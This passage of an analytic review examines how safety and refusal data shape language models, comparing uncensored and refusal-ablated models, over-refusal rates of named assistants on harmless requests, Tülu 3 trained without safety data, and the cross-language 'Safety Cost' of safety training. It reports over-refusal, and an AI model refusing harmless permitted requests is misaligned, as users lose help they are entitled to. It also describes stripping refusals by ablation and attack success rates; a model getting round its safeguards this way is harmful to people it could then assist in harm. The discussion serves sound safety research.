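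They then subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless version from its rate on the most dangerous version. The difference, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing. The table shows four of the models they tested in May 2026.

| Model | Refused: harmless | Refused: borderline | Refused: most dangerous | Refused: overall | Youden's J |
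|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

Kimi refused about twice as often as Grok overall, but most of its extra refusals were of harmless or borderline requests. It hardly distinguished between a human protein and a toxin, yet ranking the models by refusal rate would make it look the safest.

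J isn't a neutral measure of good judgement either. The most dangerous requests in the main test still describe legitimate research, such as work on a treatment for a toxin, and many biologists would want an answer. A model that helps with these requests gets a lower J, although its developer may have intended it to help.

Comparisons with uncensored models are also difficult when the original model rarely refuses the test requests. Llama 3.3 refused almost nothing in the main test, and it refused only one of 75 attempts at the 15 requests that every model should refuse. Removing its refusals could hardly change its score, so the edit would seem to have done nothing, because the original had almost no refusals on this subject to remove.

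Sokhansanj's 50 requests reflect several different ideas of what a model should refuse. Nearly half concern Chinese rules on AI and information, and one asks for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. An American developer would not object to its assistant writing the poem, but the study counts this as compliance with an unsafe request. This probably raises average compliance among the unmodified models. The gap between them and the modified models might have been wider if he had tested only requests that nearly every developer forbids.

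Separate rates would also help readers judge Hartford's argument for uncensored models, which relies largely on refusals of harmless requests. An uncensored model's extra compliance would support his case if it came mostly from XSTest's safe requests, and his critics' case if it came mostly from the unsafe ones. A single average over unsafe requests can't show which is true because it leaves out the safe ones.

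### Which models count as uncensored

All of these averages also depend on which models a researcher counts as uncensored. Sokhansanj used keywords to identify them. Lin and colleagues thought too many listings were incomplete for keywords to work, so they also looked at related models and datasets. They collected 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets from Hugging Face and linked each one to whatever it was derived from. They labelled some by reading their descriptions, then trained a neural network to label the rest from their descriptions and links. For example, a model made by tuning an uncensored model on a toxic dataset was probably uncensored too.

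This produced a list of 11,598 uncensored models. The network was right 98.85% of the time in tests on models with known labels, but those labels came from what the makers had written about their models. This figure measures how well the network predicts a maker's description, which may differ from how the model behaves.

The most downloaded model on the list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, with about 20 million downloads. It is a base model that nobody altered to refuse less. Lin and colleagues include it because they define an uncensored model as one without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards, and Mistral-7B-v0.1 has no "moderation mechanisms".

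That definition suits a study of crime, because criminals can use a model that never had safeguards as easily as one that lost them. Sellers on underground forums, for example, have advertised a malicious chatbot called WormGPT as running on GPT-J-6B, an older base model. But the definition doesn't suit a study of what happens when people remove refusals, because a base model never had the assistant training that those refusals come from. Some base models also refuse many harmful requests, so a model without moderation isn't necessarily compliant.

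Five of the ten most downloaded models on the study's list are base models, and together they account for more than a quarter of all its downloads. The total is therefore a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

### Averages over a mixed group

Nearly three-quarters of the list, 8,647 models, are compressed versions of other models. Lin and colleagues tested models made in four ways, along with the models they came from. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered, scored with the 227 phrases.

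| How the model was made | Models on the list | Answered by the new model | Answered by the models it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on uncensored data | 1,620 | 77.58% | 20.61% |
| Refusal ablation | 548 | 68.03% | 12.51% |
| Merging | 744 | 65.82% | 62.46% |
| Compression | 8,647 | 68.11% | 71.90% |

These comparisons are closer to matched pairs than Sokhansanj's two groups are, and they show why an average over all uncensored models can mislead. Training and ablation raised compliance by more than 55 points. Merging and compression barely changed it, because the makers had usually started with models that were already uncensored.

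The average effect therefore depends on which models are compared and how they are weighted. The difference between all the uncensored and all the censored models that Lin and colleagues tested was 46 points. The average change from parent to new model is 28 points if each of the four methods counts equally, but only about 8 points if each method is weighted by its number of models, because most of the listed models are compressed copies. Each calculation is correct, but only the rows for training and ablation show what happens when somebody sets out to remove refusals.

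Dataset labels are just as mixed. Lin and colleagues call a dataset "de-aligned" if its maker removed refusals and similar material, "toxic" if it contains harmful content, and "censored" if its maker applied some safety moderation. They count models trained on de-aligned or toxic data as uncensored. To check the labels, they searched 500 answers from each of ten datasets for the 227 phrases and had GPT-4o count the toxic answers.

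| Label | Datasets checked | Average refusals per 500 answers | Average toxic answers per 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-aligned | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Toxic | 2 | 96.5 | 376 |
| Censored | 7 | 58 | 15 |

The toxic datasets contained more refusals than the censored ones. The sample had only two toxic datasets, so a single unusual one could have caused this. Some of the matches may also have been harmful answers that happened to contain a listed phrase. Other refusals may have been included as examples of what not to say. Preference datasets pair a good answer with a bad one, and in a toxic dataset the bad answer may be the refusal.

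The zero for the de-aligned dataset mainly shows that the listed phrases were gone, since they came from the scripts that people use to clean such datasets.

If the toxic datasets contain that many refusals, a model trained on one of them may have more refusals in its training data than a model trained on censored data. The makers of such models taught them to comply by adding harmful answers, whereas Hartford's method only removes refusals. Averaging the two kinds of model together as "uncensored" therefore can't show the effect of removing refusals from training data.

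## Experiments that change only the safety data

Makers of uncensored models have rarely trained the same base model on two datasets that differ only in their refusals. Safety researchers have done this more often, usually by adding refusals to data that contains few.

### A few hundred refusals

An early result suggested that a model might need very few refusals in its training data to learn to respond safely. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which An and colleagues later reused in their tests. Thirteen of the examples contained toxic or malicious requests, and the researchers wrote answers that declined all or part of each one and explained why. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test requests, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It wouldn't give out a celebrity's address, but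 it was more likely to answer unsafely when a request only implied bad intent.

Zhou and colleagues didn't train another model without the 13 refusals, so their result can't show what those examples contributed. The smallest LLaMA refused about half of harmful requests before any tuning, and the larger one they trained may have behaved similarly. In An and colleagues' tests, all four base models refused more harmful requests after training on LIMA than after training on Dolly. The 13 refusals may be one reason, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

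In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared models whose training data differed only in the safety examples. They trained LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples added. The requests in these examples came from a collection of attempts to provoke an assistant into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the replies, most of which were refusals.

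The model with no added safety examples replied to 50 malicious instructions, and the researchers who read the replies judged 44 of them unsafe. Adding 100 safety examples made the replies less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful, although these examples were only 2% to 5% of the training data. Scores on three standard exams changed by less than a point, even with 2,000 safety examples. But the model trained on 2,000 was too cautious with more than half of 50 harmless requests from an early version of XSTest, which includes questions such as where to shoot a photo.

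Like Kim and Kim's experiment, these results suggest that the refusals a phrase filter misses could matter. In Hartford's filtered file of 54,974 examples, 2% to 5% would be roughly 1,300 to 2,600 refusals.

The form of the refused requests also mattered. Some models were trained to decline questions, such as how to break into a house, and others to decline instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into one. The models trained on questions complied more often when the test requests were instructions. A filter that removed refusals of only one form of request might therefore leave a model that refuses unevenly.

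### Tülu 3 with and without its safety data

Those experiments used far fewer examples than a modern assistant learns from. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) turned Llama 3.1 base models into assistants using data and code that it published. The instruction data contains 939,344 requests, about 111,000 of them (12%) from datasets on safety and "non-compliance". Ai2 trained the 8-billion-parameter model again without those datasets.

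| Score after instruction tuning | All data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 | 74.7 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| Average of all 12 scores | 60.1 | 58.0 |

About three-quarters of the fall in the overall average comes from the safety score, one of the 12, rather than from a loss of ability. The other 11 scores average 57.1 with the safety data and 56.5 without it. Ai2 also trained the full version with five different random seeds, and the overall average varied by only 0.3. So the loss of 0.6 points may be real, but few users would notice it. Removing the safety data didn't make the model more capable, and this comparison is probably the most direct test of whether refusals reduce a model's abilities.

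The experiment removed more than refusals of harmful requests. The safety datasets also contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which Ai2 included to prevent over-refusal. The non-compliance data trains the model to handle incomplete or unanswerable requests, so Ai2 removed "cannot" refusals along with "should not" refusals, much as Hartford's phrase filter did.

The remaining data probably contained refusals too. It included 100,000 conversations between members of the public and GPT-4, which presumably declined some requests, as ChatGPT did in the ShareGPT conversations. This may help explain why the model still scored 74.7 for safety. Two other assistants that Ai2 used for comparison, also built on Llama 3 base models, scored 43.5 and 47.8.

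Anyone can repeat the tests because Hugging Face hosts both Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-no-safety-data* and the ordinary version. Although nobody calls the no-safety-data model uncensored, it has a much closer censored counterpart than most models described that way.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Zahraei, Singh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Ai2's data and code and continued it into preference training. Removing the safety data lowered the model's safety score from 88.2 to 49.6 after instruction tuning, and from 80.1 to 48.4 after preference training. The first drop is about twice as large as the one Ai2 measured. General ability also fell more than in Ai2's experiment, from 67.4 to 59.5 after instruction tuning. They used different safety tests and may have removed more data, which would have left the model with less to learn from.

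They mainly studied whether safety training makes models misreport what they read. They wrote pairs of documents that were identical except for one claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other, then asked for summaries. A faithful summary reports the document's claim in both cases. On subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, models trained without safety data were more faithful, by 2.2 points after instruction tuning and 7.5 after preference training. Safety data can therefore change how a model answers even when it doesn't refuse, and comparing refusal rates would not show this.

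### Keeping the amount of data constant

Deleting safety examples also shrinks the dataset. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which studies an extra stage of training before instruction tuning, avoids this by keeping the total amount of data fixed and varying only the share of unsafe requests in it.

With no unsafe requests in the data, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 47% of the time. When all the requests were unsafe, the model refused 88% of the harmless XSTest requests, and its general usefulness score fell to 45%. Of the five mixtures, only the one with 25% unsafe requests kept both harmful answers and over-refusal below 10% and usefulness above 81%. The relation between safety data and behaviour is therefore far from linear, so halving the refusals in a dataset won't necessarily halve their effect.

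*Follow the Gradient* (2026) used Tülu data to test a method for finding and removing examples that make a model less safe, with random removal as a control. An automated attack succeeded 47.7% of the time against a Qwen model trained on all the data, 52.0% after random removal and 37.0% after targeted removal. Targeted removal therefore lowered the success rate by 15 points compared with random removal, and by about 11 compared with training on all the data.

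The same Qwen model's IFEval score rose from 37.2 with all the data to 46.1 after targeted removal, but it rose almost as much, to 45.2, after random removal. The choice of examples therefore had little to do with the improvement. The score for the full dataset also varied widely between training runs.

Another way to keep the dataset the same size is to rewrite answers instead of deleting them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) did this with Ai2's OLMo 2 7B, changing the answers in the training examples that most influenced the model's refusals. Rewriting them to favour refusal made the model refuse harmful requests more often, but it also made the model refuse more of the harmless requests in XSTest. Rewriting them to discourage refusal greatly weakened the model's refusals.

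### Safety Cost

Most of these experiments measure refusals or harmful answers. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, asked instead how much safety training costs a user who makes a harmless request, and whether the cost depends on the user's language. They define

Safety Cost = P(unaligned model's answer judged more helpful than aligned model's answer)

The aligned model has had safety training, and the unaligned one is the same model without that training or with its effects removed. A score of 50% means that neither model gives better answers overall. Below 50%, the aligned model's answers are usually better, which can mean that safety training did no harm or that the unaligned model is worse for some other reason.

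Yoon and colleagues used harmless requests that look sensitive, because ordinary requests rarely trigger a model's safety training. They also compared the two models in the same language. A model may write poor answers in Thai because it learned little Thai, but that weakness should affect both versions.

The main experiment compared four chat models with a publicly available refusal-ablated version of each, using 300 requests in English and in five other languages. GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, with instructions not to reward refusals or moralising. Three native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese checked samples of its choices. When GPT-5-mini and the speaker both picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time.

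Some of the difference in helpfulness came from refusals. Llama 3.3 declined to give historical examples of homemade explosives, while its edited version listed some. Other differences were subtler. When asked how to test security cameras, both versions of Qwen2.5 gave sensible steps, but the judge slightly preferred the edited model's answer because it included a few more checks. A single pair of answers is weak evidence, since the length of a model's answer can vary from one run to the next. But across two of the three sets of requests, the models' refusal rates differed much less than their helpfulness scores did.

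The table gives the Safety Cost in English and the average difference in the other five languages. It also shows how ablation affected harmful answers in English and scores on a set of multilingual exams.

| Model | Safety Cost in English | Average difference in other languages | Unsafe answers before and after ablation | Exam score before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | +0.6 | 7.9%, 30.5% | 68.9, 68.5 |
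| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | +10.9 | 6.7%, 66.0% | 69.5, 68.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | +19.3 | 5.4%, 83.8% | 66.0, 62.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | −10.3 | 6.7%, 78.7% | 69.2, 65.5 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently has greater drawbacks for people who use other languages than for English speakers. Their results clearly support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but there is almost no average difference for Llama, and the difference is reversed for Qwen3. They suggest that Qwen3's safety training doesn't take effect outside English. But Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 3% to 10% of harmful requests in the other languages, compared with 7% in English, so its safety training seems to work about as well in all of them.

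The word "cost" is also misleading for some of these models. Gemma's score of 17.5 means the safety-trained version usually gave the better answer in English, even though the judge had instructions to favour the model that answered more. Ablation may have damaged the edited Gemma, which lost nearly four points on the exams. That can't fully explain the result, because Qwen3 lost almost as much and its edited version still won slightly more often in English.

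Yoon and colleagues checked for such damage in several ways. On the exams, ablation lowered scores by similar amounts in every language. They also compared the models on 300 ordinary requests. On these, Qwen2.5's gap between English and the other languages disappeared, and Gemma's fell from 19.3 points to 6.2. Most of the gap therefore seems to depend on the requests looking sensitive, although about a third of Gemma's remains unexplained. When they compared only answers of similar length, both models' gaps shrank by about 30%.

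### Checking with matched checkpoints

An ablated model has still been through safety training, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base, each on 80,000 examples. Both learned from the same 60,000 multilingual instruction examples. The remaining 20,000 were general examples for one model and, for the other, English safety examples chosen according to Ai2's published recipe for its OLMo 3 models.

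The table compares the Safety Cost from this pair with the estimate from the released Qwen3 32B and its ablated version. Yoon and colleagues left out Korean because the small models often wrote broken Korean.

| Language | Matched pair, Qwen3 8B | Ablation, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |

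The loss is largest in English by both methods. The loss in Chinese is 16.4 points smaller than in English in the matched pair, but only 1.8 points smaller with ablation. Yoon and colleagues attribute this difference to Alibaba's own safety training, which they think concentrated on Chinese, whereas their 20,000 safety examples were all in English. That is plausible for a Chinese company's model, but nobody outside Alibaba can check it against the training data.

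Other explanations are possible because the two estimates differ in more than the method. One model has four times as many parameters as the other, and the safety recipes differ. The researchers also replaced one of the three sets of test requests and had the judge read each pair once instead of twice. With 300 requests per language, chance alone could move each score by about three points, which is too little to explain the disagreement over Chinese.

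The agreement on English is encouraging but modest evidence, because unrelated methods would put the same language first one time in five. An appendix table gives different figures for Qwen3 32B, which average 41.3 in English and 47.5 in Chinese. These probably come from the model's reasoning mode, which Yoon and colleagues didn't use for the comparison with the matched pair. If so, the language ranking for the same weights depends on whether the model reasons before it answers.

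Even the matched pair doesn't isolate the effect of refusals. The model without safety data was trained on extra examples in all the languages, while the other was trained on extra examples in English. The safety examples may also have taught a fuller style of answer than the general ones. That could explain why the judge usually preferred the safety-trained model outside English, where it had received no safety examples. A better-controlled test would have given both models the same sensitive requests in the same languages, with refusals for one and answers for the other.

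Yoon and colleagues had the resources to train only one family of models, and they chose Qwen3, where the disadvantage is greatest for English speakers. They acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't confirm their main finding, that speakers of other languages are at a greater disadvantage in Gemma and Qwen2.5. It supports the narrower claim that ablation didn't create the pattern in Qwen3.

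### Ablation or retraining

In the appendices to the same study, Yoon and colleagues argue for using ablated models as controls. Base models are unsuitable because they often fail to hold a coherent conversation. An assistant trained only to be helpful would be ideal, but companies seldom release one. Companies also tend to build these models for attack testing, so there's no guarantee that they are free of safety training. Some hobbyists tune ablated models further to repair the damage, but Yoon and colleagues avoided those because the repair data would introduce another difference.

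Their strongest argument for ablation is that it needs no training data. Meta and Google haven't published the safety data for Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, so a retrained version, unlike an ablated one, would differ from the released model in ways nobody could list.

Ablation removes safety training less precisely. The edited Llama gave unsafe answers to only 30.5% of harmful requests, so much of its safety training had probably survived. This could be why its Safety Cost hardly varied by language on average. Ablation can also remove too much, because some refusals come from pretraining and the edit may suppress those along with those learned in safety training. It can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals, as Fafuła found with share-price predictions.

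With retraining, the researcher knows exactly which examples changed, but the result applies to the recipe and model that the researcher could afford. Retraining is clearly the better control for studying the effect of refusals in a dataset, because ablation doesn't change the dataset. Outsiders studying a particular company's model usually have no alternative to ablation, and they should at least check how much refusal behaviour the edit removed and what else it damaged.

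A company can avoid this choice by retraining with its own recipe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. One learned to refuse unsafe requests, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer it safely could. OpenAI also compared two of its public models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, whose safety training differed in the same way but which also differed in many other ways. The patterns were generally similar in both pairs, but OpenAI could only know that the rough comparison agreed with the controlled one because it had run both.

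### What fully open models make possible

Fully open models give outsiders some of the same access. Ai2 published OLMo 3's training data and checkpoints from each stage, as well as the finished weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints. The table gives the ordinary assistant's share of unsafe answers to two collections of harmful requests at three points in its training.

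| OLMo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After instruction tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Finished assistant | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Nearly all the improvement came with instruction tuning, and the later stages partly reversed it. Tülu 3 8B followed a similar pattern, with its safety score falling from 93.1 after instruction tuning to 85.5 at the end of training. For models like these, the refusals in the instruction data seem to matter most, but preference training probably did more than instruction tuning to make Llama 2 Chat refuse.

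*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared OLMo checkpoints and found a similar pattern in their internal activations. The base model showed little refusal, but the model had a working refusal direction after instruction tuning.

Comparing stages is still less conclusive than retraining without the refusals, because each stage changes both the data and the training method. Latif and colleagues also tested versions of the base model trained directly with reinforcement learning on particular kinds of task. The share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the model trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. Training that wasn't aimed at safety can evidently raise or lower the rate considerably.

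People can misunderstand what a model was trained on even when the data is open. Zahraei and colleagues say the instruction-tuned OLMo 3 7B had no explicit safety tuning, but this is hard to reconcile with its low rate of unsafe answers or with the OLMo 3 safety recipe that Yoon and colleagues copied.

Even a matched pair of models can give a different result after further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed only in the last part of their pretraining data. All six refused harmful requests at similar rates after the same instruction tuning, but they diverged during the same preference training. The version whose pretraining had ended with safety-related text refused most consistently. A researcher who compared two datasets on one base model and stopped after instruction tuning could therefore miss a difference that would appear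 on another base model after further training.

Results also depend on the language of the test. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, Olmo 3.1, on 200 harmful requests. It complied with none of them in English, but with an average of 13.7% in translations into dozens of other languages. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Testing a matched pair only in English could therefore overstate or understate how effective the safety data is for most of the world's users.
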